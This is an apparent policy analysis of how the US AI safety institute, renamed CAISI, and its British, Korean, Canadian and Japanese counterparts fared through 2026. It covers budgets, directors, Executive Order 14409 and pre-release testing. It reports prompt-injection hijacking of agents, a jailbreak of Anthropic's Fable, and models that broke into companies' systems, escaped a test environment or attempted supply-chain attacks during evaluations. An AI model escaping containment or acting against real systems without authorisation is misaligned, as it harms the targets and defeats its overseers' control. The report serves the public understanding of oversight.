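| Mandate | Security testing kept, foreign AI added, effects on society dropped |
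| Money | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 |
| Staff | First director gone; other losses uncounted |
| Company agreements | Revised, and extended from two developers to five |
| Data and tools | Kept and developed further |
| Legal protections | Confidential results and permission to attack models |
| Publication | Guidelines, research and reports on Chinese models |

Congress protected NIST's funding from a cut that the administration proposed in the same month as the renaming. The proposed cut was about $628 million, or 43%, according to NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), but Congress gave the agency $1.85 billion, more than twice the request. Federal Budget IQ quotes lawmakers' instructions to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, with up to $10 million going through CAISI. The $10 million is a ceiling, so NIST could spend less, although a letter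 that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations sent to Congress in April described it as allocated to the center.

The clearest evidence that the institute's tools survived is its work on agent hijacking. An AI agent that reads someone's email may find and follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there. To measure this risk, the institute built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It published its first results in January 2025, the month Trump took office, and released improved test software for others to use.

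CAISI later built an automated system that keeps changing its attacks and develops the ones that work best. NIST reported that ordinary security tests often overstate how safe a model is against an attacker who adapts. CAISI uses the system to compare American and Chinese models, and has found the Chinese ones much easier to hijack. The new administration changed what CAISI compared, but CAISI kept working on the same technical problem.

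Agreements with companies expanded after the renaming. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships. Elon Musk's xAI had not joined when Google, OpenAI and other large companies first signed up to work with the institute. Other agencies, including the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, join the tests through a task force that CAISI leads.

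NIST did not say how many of the center's more than 40 evaluations took place before Trump took office or before the renaming, so the total cannot show whether testing sped up or slowed down.

### Did the new name protect the work or narrow it?

Supporters of the institute saw the renaming as a way to save it. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation. MeriTalk later wrote that the center had survived the transition with a different name and mission statement. On this view, dropping "safety" let the new administration keep a useful team it associated with Biden.

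Critics thought the new name reflected a loss of substance. Robertson's *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* described a shift from overall safety to national security. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that governments were directing research away from bias and discrimination, which it called some of AI's best-documented harms. Carvao (2025) took a middle position, seeing a continued commitment to standards but a change of emphasis to "secure innovation".

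The published evaluations support the first view, at least on the subjects the center tests. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published pre-deployment evaluations of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests concentrated on biology, cyberattacks and software development. In March 2026 the center was still testing models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and for software engineering skill. National security was therefore central to the institute's model testing before Trump returned to office.

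The same reports weaken the claim that the renaming ended established tests for discrimination, because neither of the 2024 evaluations had tested for it. The institute lost a stated goal more than an existing programme. This is less certain for the consortium, since some of its 280 members may have been working on fairness without publishing anything.

It is harder to show that the new name saved the institute. Lutnick had praised NIST's AI experts months before the change, and Congress rejected deep cuts to the whole agency, including parts that had kept their names. Lewis's figures also suggest that the institute was likely to survive anyway. Even the kind of handover he found most dangerous would raise an average agency's risk of closure to only about 14% for the year. The new name probably did make the center easier for Republicans to defend. In January 2026, the Republican-led House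 Science Committee (2026) called it a hub for AI technical expertise.

The critics have a stronger case about what the public gets to see. The 2024 reports covered American models by name. Both reports on particular models that NIST listed in March 2026 were about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and one examined how its models promote the Chinese government's narratives. The AI Action Plan had asked for published evaluations of Chinese models, while the memoranda let American companies receive their results in confidence. Those companies can still fix the weaknesses CAISI finds, and other agencies can use the results. But a hospital or a bank choosing between two American models learns little from knowing only how many evaluations the center has done.

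## Why was CAISI disrupted in 2026 without a change of government?

CAISI came through the change of president in fairly good shape but ran into trouble a year later under the same president, mainly because its subject had become more important. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from the public. Trump had set out on his first day to free AI from government constraints, but by May his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several White House offices moved into work that CAISI had led. By the end of July, the center had lost two directors and gone more than a month without publishing an evaluation, and the NSA was to decide which models counted as especially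 capable at hacking.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removes CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days; Chris Fall takes over |
| May 5 | NIST announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9 | News breaks that officials have told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations |
| June 12 | The Department of Commerce restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models |
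| June 30 | Anthropic announces that the government has lifted the restrictions |
| July | CAISI publishes again; Fall resigns, and NIST's director becomes acting head |
| August 3 | A White House official says the voluntary testing framework is final |
| October | Trump names Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief, as "AI czar" |

### Two directors gone in three months

Burns had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, according to a LinkedIn profile cited by MeriTalk. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising this. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time over military uses of its models, and press accounts attributed the removal at least partly to that dispute. There was also a reasonable argument against the appointment, since Burns would have overseen tests of models from a recent employer and its rivals. However,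 agencies can handle such conflicts by keeping an official out of particular decisions.

The precedent may do more harm than the loss of one director. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and many of the people who know how to test them have worked at one. If a quarrel with a company disqualifies its former staff, each new quarrel shrinks CAISI's pool of candidates. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) noted reports that, despite the quarrel, the NSA was using the company's Mythos model while the White House was turning Burns away.

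Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent almost four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. Fall resigned in July, after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* called the departure abrupt, but a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. The Commerce Department's April statement praised Fall's "scientific leadership", and the part that MeriTalk quoted did not mention a time limit. Fall then left government, and CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, announced in October that Fall had joined it as a vice president.

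Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director of CAISI. He had been sworn in as head of NIST only on June 30. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent CAISI director within weeks, but ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) described Raman as still leading both organisations in September. By early December there was no public sign of a permanent successor, so Raman was probably still acting director.

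The technical team seems to have held together better than its leadership. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written before Fall resigned, cites two people familiar with the center who said it was still testing models and doing research. Its staff included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Its funding had also grown to about $15 million for the year, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. But the center lacked influence. Officials were settling its role in White House meetings in the summer of 2026, and an acting head with a whole agency to run has little time to argue for a small center there.

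### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's official title is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up a process for the most capable models:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency) develop a classified benchmark, which is a secret set of tests for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
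2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

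The 30 days are a maximum and come before the release to partners, so the public launch may be later still. The order doesn't specify what happens if the testers haven't finished by day 30, or if they and the developer disagree about a danger. Under the order, the section can't be read as permitting a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval.

The text is somewhat unclear about who judges individual models. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which most naturally refers to the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the phrase as also covering the judgment of each model. Under that reading, the director would both set the threshold and apply it.

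Industry won a shorter window than the government had first wanted. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. David Sacks, who had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March, reportedly helped to delay the order and dropped his opposition once the window was cut to 30 days. Sacks had no official power over the testing process, yet he had more visible influence on its design than the center that already did the testing.

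The order does not name CAISI. It requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, on the tests and the framework, a requirement that was missing from the May draft. The NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce about the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before deployment, although CAISI was already doing such testing. The law firm advises AI developers but apparently overlooked CAISI's work.

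The order formally takes nothing away from CAISI. The center keeps its agreements with developers and its work on foreign models, biological and chemical dangers, and the hijacking of AI agents, none of which the classified benchmark covers. It also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work, reports that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, but it also notes speculation that some of CAISI's evaluation work was moving to the NSA.

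*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the order brought no new money and that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order. Early government access to powerful models thus returned under a president who had cancelled the earlier version. This fits Lewis's observation that the federal government rarely gives up a function, although responsibility for this one changed.

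### The halt in publishing

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They acted amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may also reflect a contest over who would run the testing.

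The security argument fits CAISI's publications poorly. The recent ones were about Chinese models, including a May 1 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so halting them could do little to hide Mythos's capabilities. The argument does have some merit, because a report that ranks models by how well they write attack code could help an attacker choose one.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a related objection in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted the need to protect critical systems, but argued that public findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

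CAISI (2026) resumed publication three weeks later, on July 17, with an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that it had completed nine days earlier. It judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software attacks. Officials had evidently decided that some reports of this kind were safe to publish, even though an attacker might find that information useful.

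A second report followed on July 23. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluated a Chinese model released only a week earlier. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The testers ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do, so at least one of the two institutes still had the access that serious testing requires. The report also shows that CAISI could still produce results quickly during a month of leadership upheaval.

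What happened after the summer is less clear. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Officials may have imposed a second halt, or the report may have referred to the June instruction. If officials ever formally withdrew that instruction, they did not announce it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic began over a military contract. In February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, replied that only the Pentagon could set such rules and declared the company a "supply chain risk". This essentially barred Anthropic from federal contracts, though many agencies went on using Claude (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). A federal judge concluded that the designation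 was an unconstitutional abuse of power (Brennan Center, *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026). The case was still in court in September.

A separate confrontation followed Anthropic's June 9 public release of Fable 5, a version of its newest Mythos model with added safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend exports of both models and bar all foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it shut both models down for everyone.

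The government said it feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could obtain the models and that people could use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that got Fable to search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

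CAISI could have helped settle that technical disagreement. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown and that officials briefed Fall on the model's abilities, but that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. Lutnick's department issued the order after a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Outsiders could not use CAISI's findings to judge between Anthropic and the government either, because that same week officials had stopped the center from publishing.

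Anthropic restored Fable on July 1, after 19 days. It had worked closely with the government to build a new system that detects and blocks jailbreak attempts. Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

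### A framework that outsiders cannot read

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on August 3 that the administration had settled the details of the voluntary tests. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to discuss the tests the next day. The need for the tests had become more obvious in the preceding days, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

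The administration did not publish the framework. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The text was still unreleased on September 10 (CBS News, 2026), and there was no sign of a public version by early December.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models on published test questions, and the questions might reveal what the NSA knows about foreign attackers. But these reasons do not justify keeping the procedure secret. Companies that have not yet joined need to know how to submit a model, how long officials may keep it, who can see it, and how to challenge a finding. The British government's memorandum with Google DeepMind shows that a government can publish terms of cooperation without revealing its tests.

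Secrecy also favours large developers, because a small developer cannot prepare for rules that only its largest rivals have read. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text released.

The framework may be less durable for the same reason. When a new official wants to change a published agreement, companies and members of Congress can point to the terms and object. If the terms are secret, the official can change them without most of the people affected finding out.

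### How voluntary is the testing?

No law requires developers to take part in the tests, and the order sets no penalty for declining. However, the order's clause ruling out compulsory licences limits only its section on testing. Lutnick's letter relied on export controls, which the Department of Commerce had until then used mainly for chips and other hardware. The department can therefore restrict a model whether or not its developer has taken part.

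Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's contract terms, but it had worked with CAISI since 2024 and the center had apparently tested Fable, so reading the case as punishment for refusing to be tested would be too simple. The case may discourage voluntary testing more than such a punishment would, because the company cooperated and still had to withdraw its product. The Brennan Center asked whether the feud with the Pentagon had influenced the June order, and the administration's allies denied that it had.

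No leading developer is publicly known to have openly refused to participate and gone on selling its models undisturbed, which would be the clearest evidence that participation is a free choice. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 does not show whether its participation was a free choice, because the delay came two weeks after the order against Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to avoid the same treatment. Participation remains legally voluntary, but a company that refused would take a serious commercial risk.

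The most pressing reason for companies to accept is predictability. A developer that plans a launch for months would rather hear about a problem during a 30-day review than three days after release, and both Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a repeatable process. Companies that help design the process also gain some say in it. OpenAI publicly urged the government to strengthen CAISI. It and others in the industry also argued that a civilian agency, not an intelligence agency, should run the evaluations.

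Companies that hope to sell AI to the military also have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the agencies that do the testing. In May, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A presidential memorandum issued in early June lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy, though it covers national security contracts, not voluntary testing.

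Participation also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service warned that participants might face more probing questions about how they build and train their models, and that a government store of sensitive model details would attract hackers. A company may accept this risk while only a few officials hold its secrets, but change its mind as more agencies join the tests.

The government had reasons to act besides a wish for control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Mythos's abilities a "step function change" and met the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. A model that can find flaws across the banking system could help banks repair them, but only if banks get it before attackers do. Early access makes this possible, whereas a test after release would come too late. Officials also wanted to avoid slowing American developers competing with China,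 which helps explain why they chose a short, voluntary review.

### What was lost and what moved

Applying the eight components to CAISI in early December 2026 gives a mixed result.

| Component | State of the center |
|---|---|
| Legal existence | Kept, with no statute of its own, though members of Congress have proposed one |
| Mandate | Still tests models, but other agencies lead on the classified cyber benchmark |
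| Money | About $15 million for the year, including loan money; none added by the order |
| Staff | Two directors gone and no permanent successor; technical team apparently intact in the summer |
| Company agreements | No known withdrawals; a second route opened through the August framework |
| Data and tools | Working in July, when the center published two evaluations |
| Legal protections | The order calls for confidentiality, but the framework's terms are secret; no protection from export controls |
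| Publication | Halted in June, resumed in July for Chinese models, unclear by November |

In May, the Department of Commerce removed the description of the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. No company has publicly withdrawn, but outsiders now have less evidence of what the companies agreed to.

Events in 2026 also count against two predictions from research on agencies. The first is that a change of party endangers an agency more than a change of leaders within one government, yet CAISI's leadership, mandate and publications were less settled in mid-2026 than a year earlier. The second is that agencies are at risk after a visible failure, but officials did not accuse CAISI of one and intervened because its subject had become urgent. Neither prediction is refuted, since both concern closure and CAISI stayed open, but a count of closed agencies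 would miss this episode.

Most of the technical work seems to have continued. The pause in publishing delayed some reports, but the two from July suggest that the team kept working during it. The center's clearest losses were two directors, a chance to inform the public during the argument over Fable, and much of its influence on decisions about the models it tests.

Work on the hacking abilities of advanced models is harder to classify. Responsibility for the official standard went to the NSA, but there is no public sign that CAISI's testers or test sets went with it. The NSA may have built on CAISI's work, since the two already cooperate, or it may have started over. It could well do the job better, because it has far more cyber specialists and knows how foreign governments attack networks. Its partners are in a weaker position, because CISA has lost about a third of its staff and the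 Treasury had little involvement in AI policy before Mythos.

Outsiders cannot check which of these happened. The benchmark is classified and the threshold is secret. The Federation of American Scientists found no outside validation of either, so it proposed independent assessors. Indirect evidence is also scarce. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer vulnerabilities, or it may have reported them in confidence.

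In the autumn, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reported that Clayton would lead a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center still belonged to NIST.

CAISI's work on biological and chemical weapons could likewise move to other agencies. In mid-2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the Department of Energy, the military and the intelligence agencies could evaluate those risks. The Department of Energy's weapons laboratories already have classified facilities and specialists in the subject. If a new model alarmed biologists as Mythos alarmed the banks, the White House would have an obvious alternative to CAISI.

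## How did AI safety institutes in other countries fare?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an easier change of government than its American counterpart. It kept its senior staff and its access to unreleased models when the governing party changed in July 2024. Its most serious interruption came in September 2026, when news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had tested them. The White House reportedly dropped the request within three weeks.

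### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with initial funding of £100 million, and in June named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Henry de Zoete, then Sunak's AI adviser, led the effort to set up the institute, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Much of the taskforce carried over, including its head of safety, Nate Burnikell, who went on to lead the institute's research unit, according to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*.

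The government promised to fund the institute each year for the rest of the decade at the taskforce's 2024–25 level, provided the institute showed that it still needed the money. The next spending review could also change the sum. Parliament passed no law to create the institute. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) still describes it as a research organisation within the science department, so ministers could close it about as easily as the American commerce secretary could close CAISI.

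The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew quickly. In February 2024 it reported that it had hired 23 researchers since October and begun testing models before their release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco. It had also published Inspect, software that anyone can use to build and run tests of language models. Its first technical results covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, AI agents and the strength of models' safeguards.

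### Labour keeps the institute

Sunak called an election on May 22, 2024, and Labour won it on July 4. AISI's list of publications has nothing between May 20 and August 23. British civil servants avoid announcements during a campaign, which probably explains the first six weeks of the gap. The rest may be because new ministers wanted time to settle in. AISI then published 15 posts between late August and December, up from eight between February and May.

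Some of those posts only advertised jobs or invited grant applications. But two reported the joint pre-deployment evaluations with the US institute, so Anthropic and OpenAI were still giving the British testers early access under the new government.

Senior technical staff stayed as well. Jade Leung had become the institute's chief technology officer under the Conservatives. In August 2025 Labour's prime minister, Keir Starmer, made Leung his AI adviser, and Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reported that Leung would divide the week between Downing Street and the institute. That gave the institute a direct route to the prime minister, while CAISI lacked such a route to the US president a year later.

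The change to a Labour government posed little threat to the institute, because Labour had campaigned on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models and wanted more government oversight of AI than the Conservatives did. Under Lewis's method of coding American agencies, Labour would still count as unfriendly because another party founded the institute. Britain's experience is good evidence that a testing body can pass between parties that agree on its purpose, but it doesn't show what a hostile government would do.

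### A new name in 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The new name was meant to emphasise the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from the aerospace and defence trade association ADS. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), presented the institute's work on AI's risks as necessary for AI to bring economic growth.

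Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its publications mostly support this. Cyberattacks and dangerous biology had been central to its work since 2024. The institute added work on crime, including a way to measure how far AI models help with fraud. It also kept studying effects on the public that have little to do with national security. In September 2025 it published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters, and in 2026 it reported on productivity at work and on models that flatter their users. The American center's new mandate, by contrast, omitted effects on society. The British institute's work may still have narrowed in some ways, since its publications don't show which projects it turned down after the renaming.

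The institute's leadership was less stable than its research. By the end of 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had become interim director, replacing the institute's first director, Oliver Ilott. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the choice would cement the focus on national security. In August 2026 the government appointed de Zoete as director and Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By September Andy Burnham had succeeded Starmer, so the institute also went through a change of prime minister within the same party, with a director only weeks into the job.

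Around the same time, the institute had a visible failure. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on. AISI disclosed the incident, announced tighter security on October 1 and published an analysis of the model's behaviour three weeks later. Carpenter and Lewis's theory implies that such a failure raises the risk of closure. The institute was still publishing major results in December, though a few months is a short time to judge by.

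| Component | Conservatives, to July 2024 | Labour, to February 2025 | After the renaming, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Part of the science department, with no statute | Same | Same |
| Mandate | Test advanced models and study their risks | Same | Security and crime emphasised; some research on society continues |
| Money | £100 million at the start, with a conditional promise to 2030 | Funding continued | About £66 million a year, by the institute's own 2025 figure |
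| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers | Technical leaders stayed | Two new directors; senior researchers promoted |
| Company agreements | Voluntary tests before release | Early access to Anthropic and OpenAI models | New agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft; Anthropic withheld a model in September 2026 |
| Data and tools | Inspect published | Dozens of ready-made tests added | Harder simulated networks built |
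| Legal protections | General exemptions in freedom of information law | Same | Same |
| Publication | First technical results | Reports on named American models | Frequent, including a report on its own incident |

### What may have kept it stable

Five explanations are plausible: funding promised for several years, a place inside a department, specialist pay, published tools, and support from both main parties. Britain had all five, so its record alone doesn't show which mattered most, though comparing it with the United States helps a little.

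The American institute, like the British one, sat inside a department and published its tools, so neither feature can explain why the British institute went through less upheaval. If the British institute closed, its Inspect tool would limit the damage because outside researchers could keep using it.

Money and pay are harder to dismiss as explanations. The British budget is several times CAISI's $15 million or so, and AISI has advertised senior research jobs at up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service rates. Both must help with recruitment. But CAISI's troubles in 2026 did not begin with a shortage of money, and its technical team reportedly held together through the summer on American government salaries. A larger budget might have made the center harder to push aside, but it would not have stopped the White House from removing a director after four days. The British funding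 promise was also not very firm, since Labour's first spending review could have cut it.

Political support has the most direct evidence behind it. A Labour government chose a director who had advised Sunak and had been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). In Washington, recent employment at Anthropic was enough to disqualify Burns. But support may partly result from stability, because ministers find it easier to back an institute with working tests and experienced staff.

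A sixth explanation is the institute's relationship with the intelligence services. In the United States, the National Security Agency took charge of the classified cyber benchmark, and CAISI lost influence. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, helps AISI design its tests, and a former GCHQ official ran the institute for months. GCHQ might have competed for the work, but it had reasons to want AISI to keep doing it. This fits Moe and Caldwell's view of how policies last in parliamentary systems, but one country is weak evidence for a general rule.

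### Washington asks to test first

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was still exposed to decisions made in the United States. On September 24, 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models.

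The official also said this was the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the openness of earlier testing, unless American agencies had been going first without saying so. Four days after Politico's story, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported tests the institute had run on OpenAI's model before its public release.

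Anthropic appears to have complied. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered the model only to a set of American organisations, though it said it was working with the government to widen access. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. No published order required this, but the Department of Commerce had forced Anthropic to shut down two models in June, so the company had good reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion.

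The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes provided for shared access to models, but it did not prevent another American office from asking companies to withhold their models. Britain could do little in response because its arrangements with developers were voluntary.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to a Reuters account of the story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and both companies had not responded to Reuters by the time it published, and the account gives no reason for the change.

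### Four days with GPT-6.2 Astra

The best evidence that access returned is a test AISI ran a month later. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that from November 10 to 13 the institute tried a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and had deliberately left no weak route into it.

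GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended, so the result does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a real company's network.

AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI had therefore given a foreign government an unreleased model without those safeguards only 30 days after the reported reversal. It is less clear whether Anthropic resumed sharing on similar terms. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models and says the institute expects to test other developers' models later. The published accounts also do not show whether American agencies had GPT-6.2 Astra before the British did.

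OpenAI released the model on November 17, four days after the Zero Energy test ended. If an American review had delayed the testers' access by a week, the same test would have run from November 17 to 20, when the model was already public. Under a strict US-first rule, the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows American agencies could use up all the time a British test needs, even if Washington never refused access.

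Harder tests make the problem worse. The earlier GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy, so four days would allow only two such attempts in a row. Testers can run many attempts side by side, but they still need time to notice a mistake and start again. A longer window might have let them correct the setup error in November. AISI instead plans to separate the two starting points, one outside the network and one already inside it, in its next version.

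SecureBio, a private biosecurity group, had more time for testing and used it to find a weakness, get a fix and check it. It received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report 18 days later, on November 13. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its outer filters disabled, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them.

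Any fix is harder to trace to the British results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests after AISI's testing. The company may have planned those safeguards anyway, since it had itself rated the model's cyber abilities "Critical". AISI may also have had the model before November 10 for other tests. It published its report on December 1, so companies defending their networks did not learn of the result until two weeks after the launch.

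### South Korea, Canada and Japan

South Korea's AI safety institute opened on November 27, 2024, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. Six days later, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached him in December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the presidency in June.

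The institute also gained a legal basis during the crisis, when parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024 that allows, but does not require, the science minister to operate a safety institute. The Democratic Party, which later took the presidency, already held the parliamentary majority and helped to write the institute into law. As in Britain, the new government therefore had little reason to see the institute as its opponents' project.

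The international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026, 13 months after Lee took office. It is encouraging that South Korea still hosted this kind of cooperation, but the meeting is little evidence of how much testing its own institute does. Being part of an established laboratory probably helped the institute during the months without an elected president, because the laboratory could keep paying researchers and running computers.

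Canada and Japan have changed leaders but not the main governing party, so they are weaker tests of whether an institute survives a change of government. Canada opened its institute within its industry department in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, and runs part of the research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation. Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau four months later, and both are Liberals. Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on cybersecurity, in February 2024. Three prime ministers held office between then and late 2025, all from the Liberal Democratic Party. Neither institute began with its own statute, but their hosts had budgets, offices and other duties, so a new leader did not have to make an early decision about a small freestanding agency.

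### The network changes its name

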